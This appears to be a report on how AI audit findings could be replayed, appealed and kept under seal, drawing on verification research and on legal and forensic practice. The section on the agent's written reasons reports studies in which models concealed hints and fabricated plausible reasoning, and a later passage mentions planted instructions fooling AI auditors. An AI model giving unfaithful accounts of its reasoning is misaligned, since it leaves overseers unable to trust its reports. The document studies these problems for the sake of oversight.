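*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step system for rerunning a model on encrypted records without showing the records to the people who check the result.

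1. The customer's request fixes the model, software, chip type and random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices).
2. An operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the output, and publishes them with a signed receipt that contains a fingerprint of each.
3. During a challenge period, anyone can dispute the result. A committee of verifiers then start their own enclaves. The holders of a threshold key check each enclave's attestation before releasing their shares to it.
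4. Each enclave decrypts the request, runs the model again and votes on whether the output is identical. If fewer than two thirds of the votes say it is, the operator loses its deposit.

The researchers ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, and all 10,000 runs matched. Changing the number of simultaneous requests by 20% made no difference, nor did running other jobs on the same chips. The system added about 1.8% to the response time, far less than the SGLang figures, but the comparison is rough because the two projects used different software and baselines.

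None of the outputs matched between an H100 and an older A100, so an arbiter who wanted an exact replay two years later would need the same type of chip. The software in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) may eventually make exact replay easier, since it produced identical results for one major type of calculation on three generations of chips.

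EigenAI does not yet cover an agent's calls to outside tools, although Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of them. In Tarn's case, the investigation log would already contain each tool result, so the arbiter could replay the model's responses one at a time, giving the model the exact input logged for each.

An exact replay still tests only authenticity. If the agent mistook the blocklist for training data, every enclave on the committee would reproduce the mistake and vote to confirm the output.

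### Allowing for small differences

Other methods accept that an honest replay may not match exactly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and ask, at each token, what the copy would have chosen with the same random seed. The score for a recorded token *t* is

δ = (ℓ(*b*) + *T*·*g*(*b*)) − (ℓ(*t*) + *T*·*g*(*t*)),

where *b* is the copy's own choice, ℓ is the model's score for a token, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the random number that the seed assigns to that token. If the copy agrees with the log, δ is zero. Suppose the log has "training" where the copy would have written "blocklist", and the totals in the two brackets are 7.31 and 7.30. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. It could not explain a gap of 3.

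More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in these tests. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between the agreed model and a cheaper version compressed to 4-bit numbers. But because it averages over many tokens, it is better at catching a substituted model than a single altered word, so the hash chain has to protect individual words.

A near-tie can also be useful evidence. If the word that decided Tarn's case beat its rival by 0.01, another run could easily have produced a different verdict, so the arbiter should order more runs before relying on this one.

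*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) sets a separate error limit for each mathematical operation in the model, based on measurements from several types of chip. No simulated attack changed the result while staying within these limits, and the system rejected no honest runs. With theoretical worst-case limits instead, up to 2.4% of attacks on one language model succeeded. TAO is designed for models whose internal numbers are public, so an overseer with a private model would have to show those numbers to at least the people doing the checking.

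Whoever sets the tolerance must also decide what to do with results near the limit. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, examine this for a market in which strangers earn money by running AI models and replaying jobs exposes cheating. Suppose honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income to false accusations, and replays catch 90% of the cheating they examine. In the most cautious version of their model, checking can both deter cheating and keep honest workers only if replays wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs. Lin and Zhang would let the judge abstain when it can't explain a difference, and leave appeals and human review to reduce the remaining errors. An arbiter should also be able to abstain, because an unexplained difference is weak grounds for a fine.

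### Finding the first disputed step

If Tarn's expert and the regulator's expert each replay the whole audit and get different results, the arbiter can find out who is wrong without repeating all of it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013. If two people start a computation from the same point and get different results, there must be a first step at which they diverged.

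The longest of Rowstron's tests, a control run with the wrong paper, made 1,228 tool calls. For a log of that length, the arbiter would first compare the two experts' fingerprints at step 614. Because the fingerprints are chained, a match means the experts agreed up to that point, so the dispute lies in the second half. If the fingerprints differ, it lies in the first half. Each round halves the number of steps left, so 11 rounds are enough to isolate one step (2¹¹ = 2,048, while 2¹⁰ is only 1,024). The arbiter then reruns that step.

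Halving is hardly necessary for a log this short. Verde skips it when there are fewer than 100 fingerprints and has each side send them all at once. Even 1,228 fingerprints would take only about 39 kilobytes.

The method is more useful within a step, because a single model response takes a huge number of calculations. Verde narrows the dispute to one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, which the referee can check with about a hundredth of the computing power the whole model needs. The referee will accept the correct result if at least one side is honest, but honest replays must match exactly. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes different chips add numbers in the same order, but it nearly doubled the time an 8-billion-parameter model took to respond. TAO uses a similar search but accepts small differences at each stage.

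Halving works because each step of a computation has one right answer, given its inputs. Disputes of judgement don't have this structure. Tarn and the regulator could agree on every file and tool result but still disagree about whether training a filter on the hospital records counts as "training on prohibited data". The search would lead the arbiter to the final verdict, which everyone already knew was in dispute, and there would be nothing to recompute. A judgement may also rest on 20 weak clues taken together, with no single step where the two sides disagree.

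*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a looser alternative in which two AI advisers look for the crux of their disagreement, meaning the premise, inference or smaller question that divides them. Either adviser may change its position. In the adversarial debates the paper uses for comparison, neither side may concede, so every debate ends in deadlock. An arbiter could also look for the crux, which in Tarn's case might be the legal meaning of "trained". But the two advisers share the goal of finding the right answer, whereas a developer facing a fine has little reason to concede anything.

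### Can the arbiter trust the agent's written reasons?

The log includes the agent's reasoning because a misreading may be visible nowhere else, but models often write reasons that do not reflect how they reached an answer.

Researchers commonly test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model admits using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports earlier work in which models trained to reason at length mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes more direct evidence from Anthropic, which traced the internal calculations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the calculations showed that the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, which the text alone did not reveal.

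If the regulator's instructions mentioned its suspicion of Tarn, the agent might follow that hint and then write a page about file contents without mentioning the hint. The arbiter therefore can't treat the omission as evidence that the hint had no effect.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model may leave out an influence on its answer because it had limited room to write, so an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites a study in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. An auditing agent probably needs its notes to keep track of hundreds of files, so its account of the search may be more reliable than its final explanation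 of the verdict. This is an inference, because these studies did not test auditing agents in disputes.

The arbiter can test a stated reason by changing the factor it cites and running the agent again. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes a version of this test in which researchers alter the factor the model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If the agent wrote that it accused Tarn because the file was in a folder called "training", the arbiter could move the file to a folder with a neutral name. Ten runs with each name would help separate the effect of the folder's name from ordinary variation. If the agent accused Tarn equally often with both names, the name was probably not the real reason.

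A log is therefore a poor statement of reasons by itself. The arbiter should treat the agent's explanation as a set of claims to check, and uphold the finding only if the logged evidence supports it without that explanation. The regulator should have to write its own reasons, cite specific files, and take responsibility for those reasons. If the agent's explanation is wrong but the files still show a violation, the regulator could issue a new finding on the correct grounds and give Tarn another chance to respond.

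### Appeals inside the enclave

In an auditor-in-a-box appeal, the developer has a fixed period to submit a correction, add missing context or propose another question. For example, Tarn could ask whether any job other than the filter had loaded the file. The model answers inside the enclave, under instructions that both sides have signed, so the appeal can't be used to smuggle data out or widen the investigation.

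A dishonest developer could keep rewording its appeal until the model accepted it. To discourage this, the enclave records every appeal and rejection in a public ledger that nobody can edit. When an appeal succeeds, the model adds a short note on what changed, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A developer that keeps rewording its appeal will have many rejections on record, whereas an honest one should have an occasional quick correction.

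That trail is ambiguous if the developer doesn't know what caused the flag. Even if Tarn were innocent, it might need six guesses to identify the blocklist as the cause, and its record would look much like a cheating developer's. If the arbiter first told Tarn which log entries mattered, Tarn could make one specific appeal, and repeated failures after that would be better evidence of manipulation.

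### When there is nothing to clear the developer

The appeal assumes that every false accusation leaves exonerating evidence somewhere. That assumption works well for the blocklist, because an arbiter can find the file's purpose in the documentation and check the job records to see which programs loaded it.

This works less well if Tarn deleted those job records in a routine clean-up before anyone accused it. Tarn would still be innocent but couldn't show it. The regulator could also hold the evidence Tarn needs. Suppose one of the telltale entries on the secret list also appears in a public medical textbook. Tarn may have trained on the textbook, but it can't point out the overlap because it has never seen the list. Only someone with access to both sides' material could find the mistake, so the arbiter must check the list as well as Tarn's files.

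It is hardest to prove that something did not happen. If the regulator says that Tarn trained on the hospital records somewhere in its data centre, Tarn would have to account for every training job and show that it had left none out.

Replay might help here if Tarn had committed in advance to its data and to saved versions of the model. Verde treats training as a series of saved versions, each of which follows from the last version and the next batch of data. An expert could therefore rerun parts of the training and check that the listed data produced the model, because hidden data would give a different result. But rerunning everything would take at least as much computation as the original training, and Verde's exact replay works only on a single graphics chip so far. Spot checks would take less computation but could miss hidden data. If Tarn had used the hospital records in 100 of 100,000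 training steps, rerunning 1,000 steps chosen at random would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of those 100.

Even a complete replay would clear only that one model, since Tarn could have trained another in secret. An arbiter should therefore not treat a failed appeal as confirmation of guilt. A fairer rule would hold missing records against Tarn only if the audit agreement had obliged it to keep them, and would otherwise require the regulator to identify a particular model, job or file.

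### Choosing the reviewers

Human experts can interview Tarn's engineers, notice when a question makes no sense, and take responsibility for an answer. But they are slow. At two minutes per tool call, one person would need about 41 hours to read a log of 1,228 calls. People also miss things in long records, and they remember the secrets they read.

A second AI auditor could read the whole log inside an enclave, which would then erase its memory. The danger is that it makes the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that text which deceives one model tends to deceive others from the same family, and that models tend to prefer writing like their own. They express the problem with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the reviewers are worth

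*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the nine AI judges whose votes were worth about two, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, even 100 judges would be worth only 2.2.

Suppose two reviewers would each misread a file like the blocklist 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would misread it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, both would misread it about 5% of the time, so a second opinion would still help, but much less than if the errors were independent.

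An outside firm doesn't solve this if it uses the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an outside auditor whose AI shares a model family with the system it audits would catch and report 8.9% of the faults that system had missed because of planted instructions. With models from different companies, fixed checks written in ordinary code and attested records, the figure would be 77.3%. Both figures come from a mathematical model with assumed inputs, not from real audits, so the direction of the difference matters more than its size.

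People and AI systems can share errors too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. In later theory, such failures occur because some cases are hard for everyone. A badly named blocklist, for example, might fool a human expert and two different models. If the arbiter shows all of them the original accusation first, they may also start from the same assumption.

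A mixed panel would probably work best for Tarn. An ordinary program would list every job that loaded the disputed file. A model from a different family would examine the same material without seeing the first agent's verdict, and a human expert would do the same with the most important files. The panel would compare answers only after these steps were finished. Ghanem and Al-Bander would leave the final opinion to a named person with the authority to withhold it. If the panel still disagreed about a fact after checking the same files, that person could order more searching.

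## How do other fields keep evidence sealed until a dispute?

An arbiter can order a further search only if someone has kept the material. Police forces, food inspectors, anti-doping agencies and air accident investigators already have rules on what to keep in case of a dispute and who may open it. Police and accident investigators keep recordings of what people said, while food inspectors and anti-doping agencies keep part of what they tested for retesting.

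### Police interviews

Code E, made under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), normally requires police in England and Wales to record their interviews with suspects. The Home Office's *PACE Codes E and F 2018* (2018) describes the recording as a safeguard for suspects against an inaccurate account of what they said, and for interviewers against unfounded complaints.

If the police record an interview on a disc or memory card, they unwrap it in front of the suspect and produce two recordings, a master and a working copy. The interviewer seals the master before it leaves the suspect's presence, signs the label and asks the suspect to sign it too. If the suspect refuses, the interviewer calls in another officer, preferably an inspector, to sign it.

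The police keep the master recording. If it must be opened for a trial or appeal, a representative of the Crown Prosecution Service must be present, and the defendant or their lawyer must have a reasonable opportunity to attend and to reseal it afterwards. In other cases, such as a civil claim against the police, each party can normally send someone. If a party does not come, an independent person should attend, or the police should film the opening. The officer in charge may exclude the parties if their presence could prejudice an investigation or endanger somebody.

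If the equipment fails and loses the whole interview, the interviewer seals the failed disc in front of the suspect and starts again. This presumably lets a lawyer check later that the recording was lost. An audit could treat a crash the same way. The enclave would seal the incomplete log before restarting the agent, so that an arbiter could see whether the first run had been about to clear Tarn.

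None of this sealing applies to newer devices that send recordings to a secure network. The interviewer saves the file in the suspect's presence and explains that it will go to a remote server. The server stores the file as read-only, and the police restrict and monitor access to it. Nobody signs a label, and the code gives the suspect no right to be present when someone opens the file. A July 2026 version of the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *PACE Code E* (2026) also has separate sections for the two kinds of device.

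Read-only storage is convenient, but the suspect has to trust whoever runs the server. Giving the suspect a fingerprint of the file at the end of the interview would serve much the same purpose as the signed label, though Code E does not require this. Tarn should likewise receive the log's fingerprint before the enclave shuts down.

### Food samples

*The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013* (2013) normally require an officer who takes a food sample for analysis to have it divided into three parts. The business gets one part, the public analyst, who tests food for the local authority, gets another, and the authority keeps the third. If there is a dispute, the third part goes to the Government Chemist, a publicly funded office that has refereed such disputes since 1875.

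The authority, the business or a court can ask for this referee analysis. The fee is usually £250 plus tax, typically about 5% of the full cost, which implies a full cost of around £5,000 per case. Without the subsidy, a small importer might abandon a good case.

The referee typically tests the sample three times on each of three days, alongside blank material and material with a known amount of the substance added. A second scientist witnesses the important steps, and statisticians check the data. The official guidance does not mention a right for either side to watch. Both sides receive the signed certificate, and the office later asks them whether they thought it was independent.

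The Government Chemist received 11 cases in 2021 and 10 in 2022. The annual reviews do not report how often the first result is upheld, so the outcomes below are counted from the cases they describe.

| Year | Cases | Product failed | Product passed | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 mixed |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 error by the official laboratory, 1 unfinished |

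These disputes usually begin with an official result against the product, so a product that fails the referee's test has generally had that result upheld. Products failed in ten of the 16 finished cases (63%). The business won five, including the one in which the official laboratory found its own error. The remaining case had a mixed result because the peanuts exceeded the limit for peanuts eaten directly but met the looser limit for peanuts that a processor will sort first.

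The figures varied in other years. FoodNavigator's *Majority of technical appeal results upheld* (2015) reports 16 referrals in 2014, including one that confirmed a finding of 46% horse DNA in a pork sausage. In the disputes over aflatoxins, sulphites and nitrofurazone in the Government Chemist's review for 2017, the public analyst and the business each won four. Businesses dispute only some results, and many of those are close to a legal limit, so these figures don't mean that a third or a half of all food tests are wrong.

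In 2022, one jasmine tea passed even though the referee measured 0.0115 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram, above the limit of 0.01. The measurement could have been off by 0.0046 in either direction, so the importer got the benefit of the doubt. An overseer could likewise refuse to fine a developer over a finding that changes between runs.

The Government Chemist found no single reason for the fall to one case in 2023. Possible causes included less sampling by local authorities, port officials' work on new border rules, and businesses not knowing that the referee existed. An overseer can easily avoid that last problem by explaining how to appeal in the same message as the finding.

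According to Bromley Council (2025), some samples have no third part because officers never divide food that a customer has complained about, though they may take a fresh three-part sample from the shop's remaining stock. A sample can also run out. Scientists examining a disputed vodka did not test it for methanol because they had too little of it, according to minutes from the Government Chemist (2026).

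### Athletes' B samples

An athlete who gives urine for a drug test divides it between two bottles, as Global Sports Advocates' *A Sample and B Sample Rules for Anti-Doping Violations* explains. The laboratory tests the A bottle and keeps the B bottle sealed. Sport Integrity Australia tells athletes who test positive that they can ask for an analysis of the B sample and attend its opening.

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a positive A sample does not prove a violation if the B sample fails to confirm it. The agency can rely on the A sample alone if the athlete waives the B sample test. Losing the B sample should therefore normally help the athlete, which gives the laboratory a reason to keep it safe.

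There does not seem to be a published figure for how often the B sample fails to confirm the first result. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes the outcomes of positive tests, for example in its *2020 ADRV Report*. For 2017, Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* gives 2,749 positive laboratory findings and 1,459 violations. The difference is not a failure rate for B samples, because an athlete can avoid a violation for other reasons, such as having medical permission to take the drug. To avoid a similar gap in the data, a regulator that used sealed logs should publish how many it opened and how many findings changed as a result.

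The same laboratory usually tests both bottles, so a faulty method could produce the same error twice. In 2016, WADA suspended its accredited laboratory in Mexico, reportedly over a false positive for the fencer Paola Pliego. The Sports Integrity Initiative notes that this laboratory had reported positives in 4.10% of its samples, the highest share of any laboratory. A high rate is a warning sign that no single appeal would reveal, though it may have an innocent explanation. Overseers of AI audits could compare how often each auditing agent accuses developers.

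### Cockpit voice recorders

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and takes charge of the cockpit recording. Under *49 USC 1114*, it may not publish the recording but must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. Staff who release anything early face discipline, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

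Section 1154 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* lets a judge release the recording to someone who sues after a crash, but only after reviewing it in private. The judge must decide that the available parts of the transcript don't give that person enough information for a fair trial, and that the recording is necessary to provide it. The judge must then issue a protective order limiting the recording to that case and to people who need it there. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must keep it under seal.

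Criminal defendants can receive recordings under similar limits. A filing in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia shows that Zacarias Moussaoui, charged over the September 11 attacks, received copies of two cockpit recordings and their transcripts.

A court may examine the unpublished parts of a transcript only if the recording is unavailable, so the judge normally hears the original instead of reading a transcript of it. An arbiter could likewise read the log itself, relying on the agent's summary only if part of the log were lost.

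The law also bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who should pay. A similar rule could suit audits that exist only to improve safety, but it would not suit Tarn's case, where the fine is based on the regulator's finding.

### How the four systems compare

| | Police interview on disc | Food sample | Athlete's B sample | Cockpit recorder |
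|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What someone keeps** | A recording of the interview | Part of the food | Part of the urine | A recording of the cockpit |
| **Who seals or divides it** | The interviewer, in front of the suspect | The officer who takes it | The athlete | Nobody; the law restricts access |
| **Who keeps it** | The police | The authority | The laboratory | The NTSB |
| **What opens it** | A trial, appeal, complaint or further investigation | A request from either side, or a court order | The athlete's request after a positive test | A judge's decision that a fair trial requires it |
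| **Who may attend** | The prosecution and the defence | No right in the guidance | The athlete | The judge alone at first |
| **If it is missing** | The interview starts again if the loss comes to light at once | The officer may take a new sample if stock remains | The positive result normally can't stand, unless the athlete waived the test | The court may turn to the unpublished transcript |
| **If it disagrees with the first account** | The recording shows what people said | The referee's result normally prevails | The positive result does not prove a violation | The judge can compare the recording with the transcript |

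In three of the four systems, one side or its laboratory keeps the evidence, and safeguards such as a signature on the seal or a second portion held by the other side protect against cheating. Using five neutral key holders would be stronger than any of these arrangements, but more expensive.

### Keeping a record and keeping a sample

A recording of a police interview captures the event in dispute, so a court can listen to it if the suspect denies confessing. A sealed audit log is closer to a laboratory's notebook, because it records the agent's investigation of Tarn's training rather than the training itself.

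Sometimes a laboratory's records are enough to settle a dispute. In 2024, an official laboratory reported 0.08 milligrams of the pesticide bifenazate per kilogram of passion fruit. The Government Chemist (2025) accepted the dispute, but before the third part of the sample arrived, the laboratory found a mistake in its calculations and changed its result to "not detected", so nobody had to test the fruit again. An arbiter could correct Tarn's finding just as easily if the log showed that the agent had opened the blocklist and misread it.

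In another dispute that year, over the pesticide propiconazole in basmati rice, the referee had to take new measurements. Every result was below the level the laboratory could reliably report, so the referee recorded the pesticide as not detected. Even a perfect record of the first test might not have shown this, because a laboratory can accurately record a wrong reading. Likewise, if the agent skipped a folder containing the records that clear Tarn, the arbiter needs that folder as well as the log.

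A second sample can reveal a laboratory's error, but not a problem that arose before the sample was split. If someone spiked an athlete's drink, both bottles would test positive. Similarly, if Tarn hid its training data before the audit, an exact copy of what remained would lack that data.

Physical samples can also differ from one part to the next. In four disputes over sulphites in dried apricots, laboratories got widely different results. The Government Chemist attributed this mainly to differences between individual apricots, which remained because laboratories had chopped the fruit coarsely to avoid losing the gas they were measuring. Digital copies don't have this problem, since a matching fingerprint shows that two copies are identical. Any number of experts can also examine a file without using it up.

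Choosing too little material can still mislead. The disputed figs of 2023 were tested as three laboratory samples, which contained 8.3, 0.2 and less than 0.1 micrograms of aflatoxin B1 per kilogram. Only the first result exceeded the limit of 6, but it was enough to fail the whole sample. An arbiter who kept only the folders the agent had cited could likewise miss the decisive evidence, so the copy should cover everything the agent could open.

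The anti-doping rule for disagreements would not transfer well to AI audits, because it relies on a competent laboratory finding the same drug twice. Egler and colleagues measured a detection rate of 60.1% for violations and a false positive rate of 5%. If an accusation needed confirmation from one more run at those rates, and the errors were independent, the second run would clear 95% of the innocent developers who appealed, but also about 40% of the guilty ones. The food referee's approach is a better model, since it uses repeated tests and a more careful method than the first laboratory used.

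### Sealing the audited material too

An open-ended AI audit may therefore need both a sealed log and a sealed copy of the audited material. The arbiter can use the log to see where the first investigation may have gone wrong, and someone can use the copy to investigate again. Food law comes closest to this combination, since the referee has the third part of the sample and the official laboratory can recheck its own working. Applying this combination to AI audits is an inference from these older systems, and nobody has publicly tested it.

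For Tarn, the copy would contain its training data, code and job records as they stood when the audit began. It would also need the regulator's secret list and, for any replay, the agent, including the exact model.

Losing the copy would be much more dangerous than losing the log. A stolen copy of Tarn's data could help a competitor for years, whereas a stolen bag of rice is worth very little. Tarn's own files should probably stay on its premises, on encrypted drives that both sides have sealed and signed. The neutral holders would each keep part of the key, and the regulator's list would stay encrypted separately.

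The commitment made before the audit would reveal any change to a file, and the agreement should treat a destroyed file as a refusal to open the log. A second encrypted copy stored elsewhere would protect Tarn against accidental loss, but it would also give thieves another copy to steal.

Tarn can make the copy without doubling its storage by taking a snapshot, which many storage systems support. A snapshot preserves the old version of a file only when someone changes or deletes it. If Tarn changed 2% of its data during the dispute period, the snapshot would take up roughly 2% of the original space. But a snapshot on the same drives would be lost if those drives failed, so Tarn should make full copies of the most important records, such as the list of training jobs.

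The arbiter should normally open the log first, because it is smaller and may settle the dispute, as the laboratory's own calculations did for the passion fruit. If the log points to a file the agent never read, the arbiter can open that part of the copy. A new search of everything would be necessary only if the log were lost or showed that the whole investigation was unreliable.

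## How do courts use evidence that one party may not see?

The log holds both sides' secrets, so once an arbiter has opened it, someone has to decide who else may read it. Courts deal with similar conflicts over trade secrets, wiretaps, child protection files and intelligence reports. The table lists their main procedures, from most to least open.

| Procedure | Who sees the evidence | Main drawback |
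|---|---|---|
| Protective order | The other party and its lawyers, who must not pass it on | Someone may break the order |
| Outside lawyers and experts only | The other party's advisers, but not its employees | The advisers can't show the employees what they found |
| Supervised inspection | An expert, in a controlled room | The restrictions may prevent a proper test |
| Gist | Only the side that holds it; the other party gets a summary | The summary may omit the detail that matters |
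| Special advocate | A security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests | The lawyer usually can't discuss the evidence with that party |
| In camera review | The judge alone | The judge may not recognise what matters |

The order is only approximate, and courts combine these procedures. A judge may read the evidence alone before choosing another procedure, as with cockpit recordings. An excluded party may get both a gist and a special advocate.

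If Tarn's engineers could read the log under a protective order, they would probably recognise the blocklist from its filename. An outside expert might need to ask them what the file was for, but could do so without mentioning the regulator's list. A special advocate could notice the file but be unable to ask anyone at Tarn about it. A judge reading alone would see a file full of stolen hospital records and might well conclude that the agent was right.

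### Alderman and Ritchie

American courts have sometimes let a judge review evidence alone and sometimes refused. The leading case against the practice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alderman v. United States* (1969). The defendants, some convicted of conspiring to send murderous threats and others of conspiring to pass defence information to the Soviet Union, learned after their convictions that the government had secretly recorded conversations, perhaps illegally. They were entitled to exclude any evidence that came from illegal recordings of their own conversations or of conversations on their premises. The government proposed that the trial judge read the records in private and give the defendants only what was "arguably relevant".

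The Court refused. A judge might miss the significance of a chance remark, a caller's identity or even a way of speaking that someone who knew the defendant's life would recognize. The majority thought a judge working alone would find it hard even to compare the transcripts with the trial evidence. It considered working out which remarks had helped investigators build their case too complex, with too great a margin for error.

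The ruling also limited the harm from disclosure. Each defendant would receive only the recordings he had a right to challenge, and would already know much of what they contained. The trial judge could order him and his lawyers not to share the recordings. If the government still considered disclosure too dangerous, it could drop the case.

*Alderman* does not rule out private review for simpler questions. In *Taglianetti v. United States*, also from 1969, prosecutors gave a man convicted of tax offences what they said were all his recorded conversations. The trial judge privately checked the other records to make sure the prosecutors had identified his voice correctly, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this. A concurring opinion in *Giordano v. United States*, decided by the same court that year, added that *Alderman* did not stop judges from deciding in private whether the surveillance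 was lawful.

The main opposing authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987). Prosecutors had charged George Ritchie with raping his 13-year-old daughter. He asked for a child protection agency's file, which he thought might name helpful witnesses. The agency refused, and the trial judge upheld the refusal without reading the whole file. After a jury convicted Ritchie, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that his lawyer should have been allowed to search the file, because an advocate may notice relevant evidence that a neutral judge would miss.

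The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that someone had to check the file, but only the trial judge. If the file contained information that would probably have changed the verdict, Ritchie would get a new trial. The Court acknowledged that having only the judge review the file denied Ritchie the benefit of an "advocate's eye", but accepted this because children and neighbours might stop reporting abuse if an accused parent could read what they had said.

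The cases differ mainly in where the records came from and whose secrets they contained. In *Alderman*, the government had made the recordings itself, and it had to show that its evidence did not come from them. Ritchie wanted another agency's file about a child, and there was no sign that the prosecutor had seen it either. The judge's task differed less, because a detail in a family's file, like one in a recording, can mean more to someone involved than to a judge.

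Most of Tarn's log is closer to the *Alderman* recordings. The accuser's agent compiled it from Tarn's own files, and an odd folder name may make sense only to the engineer who chose it. Tarn would learn little new from those files, although the agent's searches might hint at what was on the regulator's list. The list partly resembles Ritchie's file, because it contains other people's medical information and would lose its value if Tarn could read it. But the regulator has seen the list and based its accusation on it, so withholding it puts Tarn at a disadvantage that Ritchie did not have.

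If an arbiter does review something alone, *Ritchie* provides useful safeguards. The accused must first give a plausible reason to think the file contains helpful evidence. They can then ask for a specific item and argue for its release, as Tarn could with the job records for the blocklist. The judge must also reconsider the file if something in it becomes important later. The UNC School of Government's guide for North Carolina judges, *Pennsylvania vs Ritchie Defendant's Right to 3rd Party Confidential Records*, also covers sealing the evidence after the review. An arbiter should do this too, so that an appeal court can check what the arbiter withheld.

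### What a company must receive

*Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) sets a minimum for what the US government must disclose to companies it acts against. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) decided that the purchase threatened national security, and the president ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had sent written arguments and met officials, but had never seen the evidence against it.

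A federal appeals court ruled that the order had unlawfully deprived Ralls of property worth $6 million. The court said the government should have told Ralls what it intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and let it rebut that evidence. The meetings were not enough because Ralls could not tailor its arguments to concerns it did not know about.

The case went back to the lower court, which ordered the government to hand over the unclassified documents and let Ralls respond. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* notes that CFIUS had never before had to share its factual evidence with foreign investors.

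*Ralls* lets the government withhold classified evidence, but a regulator's list isn't classified just because the regulator wants it secret. The ruling also leaves a less obvious gap for automated audits. It covers the evidence "on which the official actor relied", so a regulator that had never opened the log could argue that it had relied only on the agent's one-sentence verdict and needed to disclose nothing else. To prevent this, the audit rules should treat any evidence the agent relied on as evidence the regulator relied on.

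The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has gone further than *Ralls*. It has said that an agency should give the person affected some idea of what the classified evidence contains too, for example through an unclassified summary.

In Britain, some people have a right to such a summary. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreigners whom the British government had detained as suspected terrorists. They could appeal to a commission, but it heard some of the evidence without them. Four months after the judgment, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied it to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' activities without requiring a criminal conviction. Macdonald (2009), in *New Judgment*, reports that all nine judges agreed that a control order could not rest solely or decisively on material that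 the person had not seen even in summary.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, Lord Phillips said that the person facing the allegations must know enough about them to give their lawyers "effective instructions". The hearing can then be fair even if that person never learns the details or the sources.

By that standard, telling Tarn only that it had "trained on prohibited data" would not be enough. A better gist would include the file's name and the fact that six jobs had loaded it. Tarn could then explain the blocklist without seeing the regulator's list. The gist should leave out the number of telltale entries in the file. If the blocklist had 50 excerpts and Tarn learned that 40 were on the regulator's list, it could remove all 50 from its training data and be sure it had removed those 40.

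The rule can force a government to choose between keeping evidence secret and using it to support its case. Mr Justice Collins describes two control orders from 2009 for which a judge required the government to disclose more after *AF (No 3)*. The minister decided in both cases that this was not possible. If the secret material was decisive, the government could no longer rely on it to justify the orders. A regulator that refused to provide an adequate gist should likewise have to withdraw its finding.

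### The trouble with special advocates

A special advocate for someone under a control order could talk to that person freely before receiving the secret evidence, but needed the court's permission to talk to them afterwards. The advocate therefore usually had to ask questions before knowing which ones mattered.

When former Guantánamo detainees sued British security agencies, a judge ruled that the court could hear evidence in the detainees' absence, and described special advocates and closed hearings as firmly established in the legal system. The human rights groups JUSTICE and Liberty intervened to oppose the spread of these procedures to ordinary lawsuits, warning of serious and potentially far-reaching harm to the administration of justice. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not introduce closed hearings into ordinary civil claims unless Parliament authorized it, which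 it did in 2013.

The government's best defence of special advocates is that the alternatives may be worse. The UK Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an employment dispute about security vetting. Without closed evidence, the court reasoned, the Home Office would routinely have to pay claims that lacked merit, or courts would have to refuse to hear such cases at all. It thought special advocates could usefully protect the claimant's interests. Tariq was seeking compensation, not defending his liberty, and the court did not treat a gist of the closed evidence as an absolute right in that setting. A company contesting a fine in Britain therefore can't assume that *AF (No 3)* would guarantee it a gist.

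That defence is strongest when disclosure could expose an informant. It is weaker for Tarn, because an outside expert could see the regulator's list under a protective order and still question Tarn's engineers. If the parties used a special advocate, the arbiter could let the advocate ask Tarn about 20 files at once, including the blocklist. Tarn could then explain what each file was for without learning which one mattered.

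### Access to the accuser's software

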